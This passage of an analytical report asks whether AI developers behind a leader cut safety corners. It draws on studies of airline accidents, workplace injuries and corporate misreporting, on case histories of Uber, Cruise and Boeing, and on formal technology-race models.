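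Less profitable airlines were more inclined to sell aircraft after such an accident. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that, among airlines with better-than-average safety records, low-profit airlines increased their aircraft sales by 55% after such an accident, compared with 29% for high-profit airlines. Among airlines with worse-than-average records, low-profit airlines were 50% more likely to sell than high-profit ones. Less profitable airlines were also more inclined to sell when media coverage of their planes was at its worst.

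Gaba and Greve think that managers who miss several goals at once start to worry about survival and give priority to whichever goal matters more for it. After a crash, a poor airline might not survive a scandal that a rich one could. This is the same idea as March and Shapira's survival point, except that here the worry about survival makes a struggling company spend more on safety.

Struggling airlines are not necessarily safer. Gaba and Greve accept the evidence that safety gets worse when profits are low. They point out that senior managers decide which aircraft to buy and sell, and know what another accident would do to the company. Airlines also cut costs in other parts of the business, and senior managers may even replace aircraft partly to make up for those cuts. An AI developer in difficulty could behave similarly. After a public scandal, it might withdraw a model or announce new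 safeguards while giving its testers less time than before to check the next release.

### Injuries at work

Studies of workplace injuries cover many more industries. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied the profit that stock market analysts expect, a target that managers of public companies watch closely. Their CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), mentions that eBay's share price once fell 22% after the company missed the forecast by a penny.

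The researchers matched company accounts with injury records from individual workplaces, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) collected between 2002 and 2011. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, this gave them more than 35,000 yearly records from 868 companies. They left out financial and regulated companies.

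Companies that met the forecast, or beat it by no more than two cents a share, had an injury rate about 12% higher than other companies. Before adjustment for differences between companies, the median workplace in this group had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at other companies.

Companies that missed their forecasts, even narrowly, had lower injury rates than those that just met them. If pressure alone caused injuries, the companies that narrowly missed should have had just as many, since they were presumably under as much pressure. The injuries seem to come from what managers did to reach the target. Among companies that just met their forecasts, injuries were higher where output per worker was higher and where discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, had fallen further than expected. If that carries over to AI, a developer that just manages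 to release its model on time is more worrying than one that releases it late.

Other researchers have used the same approach to study other kinds of harm. *UCLA Anderson Review* describes a study in which American companies released 15% more toxic substances in quarters when they were close to their forecasts than in quarters when the result was not in doubt. In another study, companies that just met their forecasts were nearly 14% more likely to underpay workers illegally.

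Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, looked instead at firms that were short of money. They argue that safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. They cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. Investigators partly blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve, made under pressure to cut costs.

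Cohn and Wardlaw used injury data from 2002 to 2009 and found that when a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, its injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6% of the average. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but that link disappeared when they compared each workplace only with itself over time.

To get closer to cause and effect, the study used three events that changed some companies' cash flow but not others': a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in the price of oil. Together these suggest that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8% to 12% of the average rate. Each event has other possible explanations, but it is unlikely that all three are misleading in the same direction.

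An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer violations of OSHA's rules, which seems to contradict Cohn and Wardlaw's results. The sample was small, and Cohn and Wardlaw point out that companies short of money may spend less on safety in ways that cause injuries without breaking any rule. This matters for AI because much of the evidence about developers concerns whether they publish policies and follow them. A developer could do both and still spend less on preventing harm.

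More money doesn't always make workplaces safer, however. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found that injuries and safety violations at American metal mines increased substantially when metal prices rose, even though the mines were earning more. Injuries fell when mines received extra cash without any change in the value of what they mined.

The difference is how much revenue a firm loses when it stops for safety work. If the price of copper doubles, a mine that stops for an inspection loses twice as much revenue. In the mines, this usually outweighed the benefit of having more money to spend. A leading AI developer with a very popular product is in a similar position to a mine during a price boom. It can afford more testing than any other developer, but each week of delay also costs it more.

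It is also unclear whether neglecting safety benefits companies. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was about 6% lower for each standard deviation increase in its injury rate. But *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, which covers more than 100,000 organizations in Oregon over 25 years, found that those with safe workplaces were significantly less likely to survive. If the Oregon result is right, competition may drive some careful companies out of business even when no manager responds to a shortfall by neglecting safety.

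### Cheating and breaking the law

Careful companies can have accidents too, so researchers have also looked at misconduct. Harris and Bromiley (2005), in *Financial Misrepresentation, Executive Compensation, and Firm Performance*, studied American companies that had to correct their published accounts between 1997 and 2002 because of errors or fraud. They matched 435 of these with 435 others of similar size in the same industries and compared the two groups' earlier return on assets (profit as a share of everything the company owns).

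Companies with returns well below their industry's average were much more likely to misreport. A company 50 percentage points below the average had an estimated chance of over 40% of misreporting within five years. That is an extreme shortfall, and the risk rose quickly only once a company was far behind. How far a company had fallen below its own past results made no significant difference.

This study is some of the best evidence that trailing competitors leads to bad behavior. It found that a company's performance relative to competitors mattered more than its performance relative to its own past. Harris and Bromiley suggest that managers may see the industry average as a minimum, or may fear that the board will dismiss them if they stay below it for years. In other studies, falling behind other shipyards had no effect on whether Japanese shipbuilders expanded, and fund managers who trailed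 outside competitors didn't reliably take more risk.

But they also found a lot of misreporting among companies that had just done very well. If a company's return was 40 points higher than the year before, its estimated chance of misreporting was over 35%. They suspect that an exceptional year, perhaps partly due to luck, sets a standard that managers can't honestly meet the next year. The leading AI developer could face a similar problem if it releases a model far better than anything before it, because customers and investors may expect the next one to be as big an improvement.

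Companies that paid their chief executives only in stock options were also more than twice as likely to misreport as companies that paid them no options. Bonuses, which were usually much smaller, had no significant effect.

*Deviations from aspirational target levels and environmental and safety performance*, by Wiengarten, Fan and colleagues, compares 187 cases in which British courts convicted a privately held manufacturer of breaking safety or environmental law between 2008 and 2012 with 187 similar manufacturers that had no conviction that year. Most cases involved worker safety. Convictions were more likely the further a company was above or below its aspiration level. This held whether companies were compared with their own past or with their industry, and the effect was strongest for companies far above their industry's average.

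These manufacturers had the fewest convictions when they were close to their targets, whereas Madsen found that airlines had the most accidents there. The results may differ because one study counts convictions and the other counts accidents. British regulators prosecute only extreme cases, such as a death or a reckless disregard of the rules. In 2017–18 they received reports of about 70,000 accidents, and only 493 companies were convicted. Convictions might therefore be a poor measure of the small lapses behind most accidents.

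The British result also depends heavily on the statistical model. In a simple comparison, the convicted companies look almost the same as the others. In each group, 65 companies were above both their own past results and their industry's average. Fifty-five of the convicted companies were below both, compared with 48 of the others. The simple correlations between convictions and distance from the aspiration level range from zero to 0.09 in size. The strong pattern appears only after adjusting for size, wages and other factors, including a correction for which companies tend to perform well. Those adjustments may be right, but the evidence is weaker than the published estimates suggest.

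Wiengarten and colleagues also describe work from 2010 by Yuri Mishina and colleagues, who found that high-performing companies were more likely to act illegally. Mishina's team offered two explanations. Success may make managers too confident that they won't get caught, or it may raise expectations so high that managers fear they can't meet them legally.

Volkswagen seems to fit the second. Before its emissions scandal it was very profitable and the world's second-largest carmaker, but it was short of its own goal of being the largest. Reaching that goal depended on selling diesel cars in the United States, and its engineers thought the American emissions limits might be impossible to meet. The company installed devices to cheat the tests.

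Wiengarten and colleagues tried to distinguish between the two explanations. If successful companies broke the law only when they had run out of other options, the ones with spare capacity, staff or inventory should have broken it less. In five of six tests, these companies didn't. Wiengarten and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overconfidence, but finding no effect is weak evidence for overconfidence or any other state of mind.

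### How far this applies to AI

Nearly all of these studies measure financial results, and an AI developer can trail in capability without being short of money. Google, for example, could use income from its other businesses to pay for as much testing as it wanted, while a startup with a better model might have only a few months of cash left. The studies of airline profits and company debt suggest that the startup would be more likely to economize on safety, whichever of the two was ahead. Being behind would matter mainly if it drove away customers and investors.

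The studies describe several kinds of pressure, and they fall on different developers. Which developers face each one is an inference from their circumstances.

| Pressure | What increased in other industries | AI developers that may face it |
|---|---|---|
| A target just within reach | Airline accidents, workplace injuries | Close followers, and a leader with a small lead |
| Shortage of cash | Airline accidents, workplace injuries | Startups that depend on new investment |
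| Results far below competitors' | Misreporting | Distant followers |
| A sudden rise in the value of output | Mining injuries and rule breaking | Any developer with a very popular product, often the leader |
| Exceptional success | Misreporting, possibly convictions | The leader, or a follower that has just improved sharply |

Only a shortage of cash and results far below competitors' clearly point to developers that are behind. A leader could face any of the others, and could also run short of cash if it had no profitable business supporting it.

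The effects might be larger in AI. Madsen expects his pattern to be stronger in other industries because aviation is so heavily regulated. Caskey and Ozel's results support this. They found a weaker link between profit targets and injuries where unions were strong, where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and where the company relied on government contracts, which it could lose over a poor safety record. *UCLA Anderson Review* puts the reduction in injuries at more than 6% for unions and 4.8% for insurance costs.

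AI developers have few equivalents. Outside scrutiny might help even without new rules. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies followed by more stock market analysts, although Caskey and Ozel blame injuries on pressure to meet analysts' forecasts. Outsiders who ask about safety may therefore have a different effect from those who ask only about results.

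Airline customers have some reason to care about safety because they are on the plane, but Savage notes in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that airlines rarely compete on it openly. Stamolampros cites research suggesting that an airline loses only about 1% of its stock market value after a crash, far less than the harm to everyone else. If someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the victims may not be the developer's customers. Both leading developers and those behind them would then have less to lose from carelessness than airlines do.

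The timing of targets also differs. Airlines compare themselves with annual profit targets, and analysts issue quarterly forecasts. An AI developer's target can move whenever a rival releases a model, so several developers might be close to a target for most of the year. If Madsen is right about attention, a close race would be worse for safety than one with a single company far ahead. But an AI developer can't plan its savings around a known deadline as an airline can, so the pressure might be less concentrated around particular dates.

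None of this research provides much evidence about rare disasters. The airlines in Rose's study averaged 1.35 accidents a year, of which only 0.17 were fatal. Even with decades of accident data, researchers struggled to measure the effect of profits. The worst harms people fear from AI have not happened, and there is no reason to assume that whatever makes minor accidents more common would raise the risk of a catastrophe by the same percentage.

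Where an airline flew also affected its accident rate far more than its finances did. In Rose's data, Alaskan airlines had about three and a half times as many accidents per departure as comparable airlines elsewhere, because of the harsh climate and difficult conditions. A one-standard-deviation difference in profits changed the rate by about 7%. For AI developers, the closest equivalent to flying in Alaska may be releasing a model that can do more damage, or releasing one to people the developer can't monitor.

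## What happened in other technology races with a clear leader?

Many emails and interviews are available from a few technology races, and they can sometimes show why managers dropped a safety measure. The race to build self-driving cars is the best documented and the most similar to the AI race. The companies relied on machine learning, spent billions of dollars before earning much, and tested unfinished products among the public under few binding rules.

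In the race to build self-driving cars, Uber was far behind the leader, Waymo, and removed safety measures in the months before one of its cars killed a pedestrian. The next serious accident involved Cruise, which had reached an important milestone before Waymo.

### Uber before the Tempe crash

Waymo began around 2010 as Google's self-driving car project, and most observers considered it the leader from the start, according to Understanding AI's *Kyle Vogt exits Cruise, leaving Waymo as the clear robotaxi leader*. Uber set up its own self-driving division in 2015. A common measure of progress was how far a car could go before the person at the wheel had to intervene. *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that Waymo's cars averaged nearly 5,600 miles between interventions in California in 2017, while Uber was struggling to reach its target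 of 13 miles in Arizona in March 2018. Differences in the roads and in how each company counted interventions could hardly explain a gap of more than 400 to 1.

On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's modified Volvos killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the inattention of the Uber employee behind the wheel, who was streaming a television show on her phone. It also attributes the crash partly to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

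Investigators found that Uber had removed or never added several protections. The table lists the reasons they recorded and what Uber did after the crash.

| Protection | Before the crash | Recorded reason | After the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second operator in the car | Removed in autumn 2017 | More test cars on the road; a new tablet simplified the work | Restored |
| Volvo's own emergency braking | Off whenever Uber's software was driving | Radar interference and conflicting brake commands | Left on |
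| Emergency braking by Uber's software | Delayed for one second, and no full braking if a crash was unavoidable | False alarms | No delay, and braking even to soften a crash |
| Safety department | None; the head of operations covered the role | None given | Created |

Volvo's braking system would probably have saved Herzberg. When Volvo simulated 20 ways she might have moved, the system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber later solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radars. It returned to public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Uber may have postponed this work in the hope of catching up, but it lost far more time after the crash than it had saved.

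The second operator sat in the passenger seat and recorded anything unusual on a laptop. After Uber removed the second operator, the driver had to record problems as well as watch the road. Uber already had reason to doubt that drivers would stay alert. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its occasional video checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that some employees objected to removing the second operator on safety grounds.

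### Did Uber cut corners because it was behind?

Uber told investigators that using one operator per car was an operational decision that let it run more test cars. More testing would have helped Uber catch up, but it also helps a leader. The reasons for switching off Volvo's braking were technical, and Waymo does not come up in either explanation.

Business Insider found a closer connection when it interviewed seven current and former employees and read internal emails. The employees described pressure to catch up with competitors and said managers feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close the division. The managers planned to impress him with a demonstration ride. In November 2017, a member of the product team asked engineers to limit "bad experiences" to one per ride for a big public demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were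 turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency.

The timing is suspicious, but the engineers gave safety as their reason. They argued that a sudden maneuver could cause an accident if nearby drivers weren't paying attention, and that the human operator would handle any real danger. A few weeks later they restored some of the car's ability to swerve but not its ability to brake hard. One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. The emails don't show whether safety or a smoother ride mattered more.

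Other evidence shows that Uber's leaders strongly disliked being second. Travis Kalanick, Khosrowshahi's predecessor, considered self-driving cars "existential" for Uber and resented trailing Waymo, according to Levine and Somerville. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had left Google and joined Uber, texted him that "second place is first loser". In another text, quoted by CBS News, he proposed a strategy to "take all the shortcuts we can find". But he didn't mention safety in that text, and both men had lost their jobs before Uber removed the second operator. Their attitude may have persisted at Uber after that, but the texts don't establish that it did.

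Khosrowshahi's doubts may have mattered more. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* also cites a report that he considered shutting the project down. The division's managers were then in a similar position to the mutual fund managers in Kacperczyk and colleagues' study, who took more risk when they had reason to fear for their jobs. Trailing Waymo probably put the division's managers at risk of losing their jobs. If so, being behind contributed to the pressure on them indirectly, through the threat that Uber would shut the project down.

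Uber was also losing a lot of money. Morris notes that many observers thought Uber's future depended on replacing paid drivers, and that the company planned to start a driverless service in Arizona by December 2018. A leader with similar losses might have hurried too. Google's parent company, Alphabet, backed Waymo, so comparing the two companies can't separate the effect of being behind from that of being short of money.

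### Cruise and the pedestrian in San Francisco

It is less clear whether Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned, was behind at all. Cruise trailed Waymo in experience and reputation but moved first in San Francisco, where the two competed most directly. Waymo had run driverless taxis in Phoenix since 2020, according to The Star's *The very slow restart of GM's Cruise driverless car business* (2024). In 2022, Cruise became the first company to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, as Mathews (2024) reported in *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup*. Waymo's driverless taxis arrived there later that year.

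In 2023 Cruise expanded quickly. One person who worked there told Mathews that the company aimed to reach $150 million in annual revenue by the end of the year, and that its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, was deciding at night where to deploy cars. One former employee said the cars "were not ready". Another said Cruise had tested them thoroughly before the first paid rides in 2022, with billions of miles of simulation. Both could be right, since a car safe enough for a small trial might cause too much trouble in a large fleet.

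Cruise halved its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire truck in August 2023, according to Fortune (2023). On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The software had misread the accident as a side collision, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

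Members of the safety and engineering teams asked whether Cruise should take its cars off the road. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it. A former employee recalled that in 2022 Cruise had reduced or stopped its fleet even for small problems. If that memory is accurate, Cruise had become less willing to take this precaution as its fleet grew.

Cruise was also slow to tell outsiders what had happened. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people for a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. It found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials on October 3. Staff planned to play a video without explaining it, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly, and nobody described the dragging aloud. California suspended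 Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office).

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and a fixation on correcting news stories that attributed the first impact to Cruise. The firm did not blame competition with Waymo, but it also did not assess whether Cruise's cars or safety procedures were good enough, so its report can't show why Cruise expanded so fast. Money is one possible reason. Understanding AI puts GM's losses on Cruise at around $2 billion in 2022, when Vogt was promising $1 billion in revenue by 2025.

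### Careful followers

*How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025) contrasts Waymo's caution in San Francisco with Cruise's rush to expand. Waymo was second to offer driverless rides in that city, so although this looks like a case of a careful leader and a reckless follower, Waymo also let a rival get ahead and did not try to match its pace. It was able to wait, and by the end of 2023 it was the only company operating driverless taxis on a large scale in the United States.

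Cruise became more cautious once it had clearly fallen behind. Its new managers called safety the company's "North Star" and told reporters in 2024 that they were in no hurry to return to the road, although The Star noted that this risked leaving Cruise far behind Waymo. GM still stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Airlines with low profits showed similar caution by replacing aircraft after a crash.

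Tesla also started its robotaxi service with a precaution that Waymo no longer used, an employee in the front passenger seat to watch the car. The service began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, nearly five years after Waymo's driverless service opened in Phoenix. The monitor may only have made up for the Tesla system's much more limited record of driving alone, so a simple count of safeguards could overstate how careful Tesla was compared with Waymo. Counting AI developers' safeguards could mislead in the same way if one developer's model needs more of them than another's.

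### Boeing's answer to Airbus

In 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling plane. Boeing, the other dominant maker of large passenger jets, had been considering a new aircraft to replace its 737. In 2011 it decided to put new engines on the existing design instead, which was quicker and cheaper. The resulting 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

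In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor. The plane had two of these sensors, but Boeing let MCAS act on a reading from only one. Boeing also left MCAS out of the manual for the pilots, who would have to take over if it malfunctioned.

After an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported their findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The first was that Boeing was under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo. The staff linked this pressure to efforts to cut costs, stay on schedule and avoid slowing production. Rick Larsen, a congressman whose district includes Boeing factories, said managers had installed countdown clocks in conference rooms, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing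 and FAA failures*.

AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* disputes the finding, calling it the most glaring of the investigation's many errors and objecting that it rests partly on a newspaper article. The countdown clocks are good evidence of schedule pressure, but a company that is ahead also has schedules to meet. The finding concerns costs and deadlines, not the decision to rely on one sensor. The committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), blames the crashes on engineers' faulty assumptions, managers' lack of openness and weak government oversight. Competition could have worsened each of these, but the link is indirect.

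Even so, Boeing fits the research on performance shortfalls better than either car company does. It had plenty of money but had lost ground in one part of its market, and firms in roughly that position tend to take the most risk.

### Rushing without knowing who is ahead

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured how much competition changes the quality of people's work, which case histories can't show. They studied structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Several teams may be working on the same protein, and the first to publish gets most of the credit. A public database records when each team collected its data and when it submitted the structure, along with several objective measures of how well the structure fits the data.

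In their model, a scientist decides how long to keep improving a result before publishing it. Another month of work is worthwhile if:

gain from better work > added chance of being beaten × loss from coming second

Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that papers on second-place projects receive 21% fewer citations. If another month of work raises the chance that a rival publishes first by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.10 × 21%, or about 2% of the paper's citations. The extra month is worthwhile only if it improves the paper enough to gain more citations than that. Researchers studying a more important protein face more rivals, so they are more likely to be beaten and have more reason to stop sooner.

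Hill and Stein estimated each protein's importance from what scientists knew before starting, then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of importance with those at the 10th. Teams finished the more important proteins about two and a half months faster, and the quality of their work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The quality gap remained when they compared projects by the same lead scientist, so the gap wasn't simply due to careless scientists choosing important proteins.

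Adjusting for proteins' size and complexity, which might make important ones harder to study, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also found that quality fell less as importance rose in publicly funded groups whose mission was to map many proteins rather than to publish first. Scientists in these groups spent slightly longer on the important proteins. In a survey experiment, researchers who believed a project was very competitive said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

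This is the best evidence here that competition itself makes people less careful, but it doesn't show that those behind are less careful than those in front. Scientists in these races can't see how far their rivals have got, and in the model no team can visibly pull ahead, so everyone has the same reason to hurry. AI developers can see the models their rivals have released, but not the ones still in testing. A leader that doesn't know how close the next company is might rush as much as a follower.

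The damage in structural biology was also easier to repair than a fatal crash during a road test. Later work eventually recovered most of the lost quality, although Hill and Stein estimate that this work cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

### When the leader has the worst accident

Being first can be dangerous even for a company that isn't careless. The British manufacturer de Havilland built the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers, the Comet, which entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in flight in 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators found that repeated pressurization had weakened the cabin through metal fatigue. Boeing's engineers could learn from these failures before their rival jet, the 707, began carrying passengers in 1958.

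De Havilland had the worst accidents because it was the first to fly many passengers at high altitude in a jet airliner. AI developers behind the leader could likewise be safer partly because they came later, even if they spent less on safety.

### The followers nobody investigates

The evidence from all these accidents is subject to selection bias, because investigators publish a company's emails after someone is hurt, and reporters then look for employees who had warned of the danger. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) describes an Uber manager who raised safety concerns days before the Tempe crash. Other companies may well have received similar warnings that never became public because no accident followed. None of these accounts draws on comparable internal documents from Waymo, so they may make Waymo look more careful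 than it was.

There are also usually many more followers than leaders. Understanding AI names seven companies that seemed to be serious rivals to Waymo in the late 2010s, including Uber and Cruise. If all eight companies had been equally likely to cause the first pedestrian death, the chance that a follower would cause it would have been seven in eight, so the fact that a follower did is weak evidence that followers are less careful. A fair test would compare accidents per mile at all eight companies, or at least find out how many of the seven removed a safeguard to catch up. For the same reason, research on AI developers' releases under pressure needs to include the releases where nothing went wrong.

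Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact. If the operator had been watching the road, few people outside Uber would have had much reason to ask why the car had only one person in it.

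## What do formal models of technology races predict for the one behind?

In a formal model of a technology race, researchers describe each imaginary competitor with a few numbers, assume that it does the best it can for itself, and work out how its choices change as it falls further behind. They can't rerun a real race to find out, for example, whether Uber would have kept a second operator in each of its self-driving cars if it had been level with Waymo.

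Formal models of technology races usually predict that when competitors differ in strength, the weaker one will take less care. The models differ on whether a competitor that is far behind will race at all. In some models, the follower's carelessness does no harm because the follower loses, and the greatest danger comes from a leader with a rival close behind.

### When teams can't see the gap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, x, between zero and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

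A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, the amount a team loses when a rival wins. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. Each team then chooses:

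s = x / (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1

With three teams and an enmity of 1, the denominator is 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and a team with a capability of 2.4 chooses 0.8. With an enmity of 0.5, the denominator would be 2, and the same teams would choose 0.75 and 1.

The weaker team takes more safety risks because it has less to lose. Cutting safety makes a team slightly more likely to win, but also makes its victory more dangerous. That added danger hurts the team only in cases where it would have won anyway, which are rare for a weak team. This formalizes the familiar argument that desperate followers take more risks.

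But the weaker team's laxness does no harm here, because it loses with a score of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 against the stronger team's 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6. The chance of disaster is therefore 20%, not the 50% that the weaker team was willing to risk. The most capable team always wins in this version of the model, so a very lax team can win only if all its rivals are even weaker.

### When everyone can see the gap

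If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level of s. To overtake it, the runner-up must set its own safety slightly below s minus the gap in capability. Its expected payoff would then be about s − gap, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile if:

s − gap > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > gap / e

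The leader therefore sets its safety at gap / e, or at 1 if the gap is larger than e. At that level, the runner-up has no reason to challenge the leader.

Suppose the leader again has a capability of 2.4 and enmity is still 1. If the runner-up has a capability of 1.5, the gap is 0.9 and so is the leader's safety. If the runner-up has 2.3, the leader's safety drops to 0.1, because any more would lose it the race, and the chance of disaster rises from 10% to 90% even though the leader is as capable as before.

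A race can become more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With three teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 3, the paper's formulas give a zero chance of disaster when teams know no one's capability, 25% when each knows only its own, and about 40% when they know everyone's. But when enmity is low and capability counts for little compared with cutting corners, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own.

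AI developers know only partly how capable their rivals are, since they can see only the models those rivals have released. Their race also has no single finish line. In the formal model, a team can't improve its capability, drop out or earn money from second place, and the losing teams never release anything that could cause harm.

### Adding luck

A small advantage doesn't always decide a real race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a similar model of two countries developing a dangerous military technology:

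chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is how far one country's score exceeds the other's, and m is how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 1, and more than 99% if m is 10. When m is low, cutting safety adds little to a country's chance of winning, so both countries take more care.

The paper also gives the follower's own level of safety. In the extreme case where the higher score always wins and both countries know the gap:

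follower's safety = (1 − e) × leader's safety

With an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the follower's is 0.1. If the gap grows to 0.8 or more, the leader's safety rises to 1 and the follower's to 0.2. So a distant follower takes more care than a close one, but still much less than the leader.

Countries that learn they are far apart therefore compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness about capabilities reduced the risk overall unless the race was highly decisive. In one illustration, openness stopped reducing the risk at m = 6, where a lead of 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. AI developers have been overtaking one another every few months, which suggests that a small lead is not yet decisive. If so, openness would probably make the AI race safer, but that could change if developers came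 to believe the next model would decide the race.

A competitor's belief about the gap can matter more than the gap itself. In 1957 the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This case illustrates the formal model but doesn't test it, and a country can build many missiles without testing them badly. Still, an AI developer that overestimates its rivals' secret AI models could also rush because it wrongly believes it is behind.

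Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In this version, overall safety is a weighted average of the two countries' safety, with the winner's weight between 0.5 and 1. Suppose the winner's safety is 0.5, the loser's is 0.1, and the winner's weight is 0.6. Overall safety is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, compared with 0.5 if only the winner's safety counted. Both countries have less reason to be careful, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This version is closer to the AI industry, where developers that trail the frontier still release their models.

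### When a follower gambles

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose how careful to be but can't choose to wait. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, countries decide whether to use a risky technology now or wait until they have learned to make it safer. The follower takes that risk only if enmity is high and it is fairly close to the leader. If enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, it doesn't use the technology unless it catches up.

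A simplified calculation shows why both conditions matter. Suppose that if the follower waits, the leader wins safely and the follower gets 1 − e. If it gambles, there is a 40% chance of a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. If there is no disaster, the follower wins with probability w and otherwise gets 1 − e as before. Its expected payoff from gambling is:

0.6 × [w + (1 − w)(1 − e)]

| Enmity (e) | Chance of winning if no disaster (w) | Payoff from gambling | Payoff from waiting | Better choice |
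|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.50 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.10 | Gamble |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.09 | 0.10 | Wait |

A follower with little chance of winning holds back from taking safety risks even when losing would be terrible, because those risks would mostly add to the chance of disaster.

The same numbers show how safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In the first row, the follower waits and creates no risk. If engineers cut the chance of disaster from 40% to 10%, gambling is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, which is better than waiting. The follower then deploys the technology, and the risk rises from zero to 10%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls this risk compensation and predicts that it can weaken or reverse the benefits of safety improvements when competitors weren't yet using the riskiest technologies.

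The two models also disagree about what happens when a follower catches up. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller gap makes the leader cut back on safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the shared risk falls when a close and hostile follower catches up, presumably because it no longer needs to take the risk. Slowing down a follower could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the leader or the follower is taking the risks.

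Enmity can come from hatred, but Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that it can also be high because the winner gains a large advantage over the loser. They suggest that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. Among companies, enmity is probably highest for one that expects to go out of business if it loses. Travis Kalanick seems to have seen Uber that way when he called self-driving cars "existential" for the company. A company with other profitable businesses, such as Google, can lose an AI race and survive.

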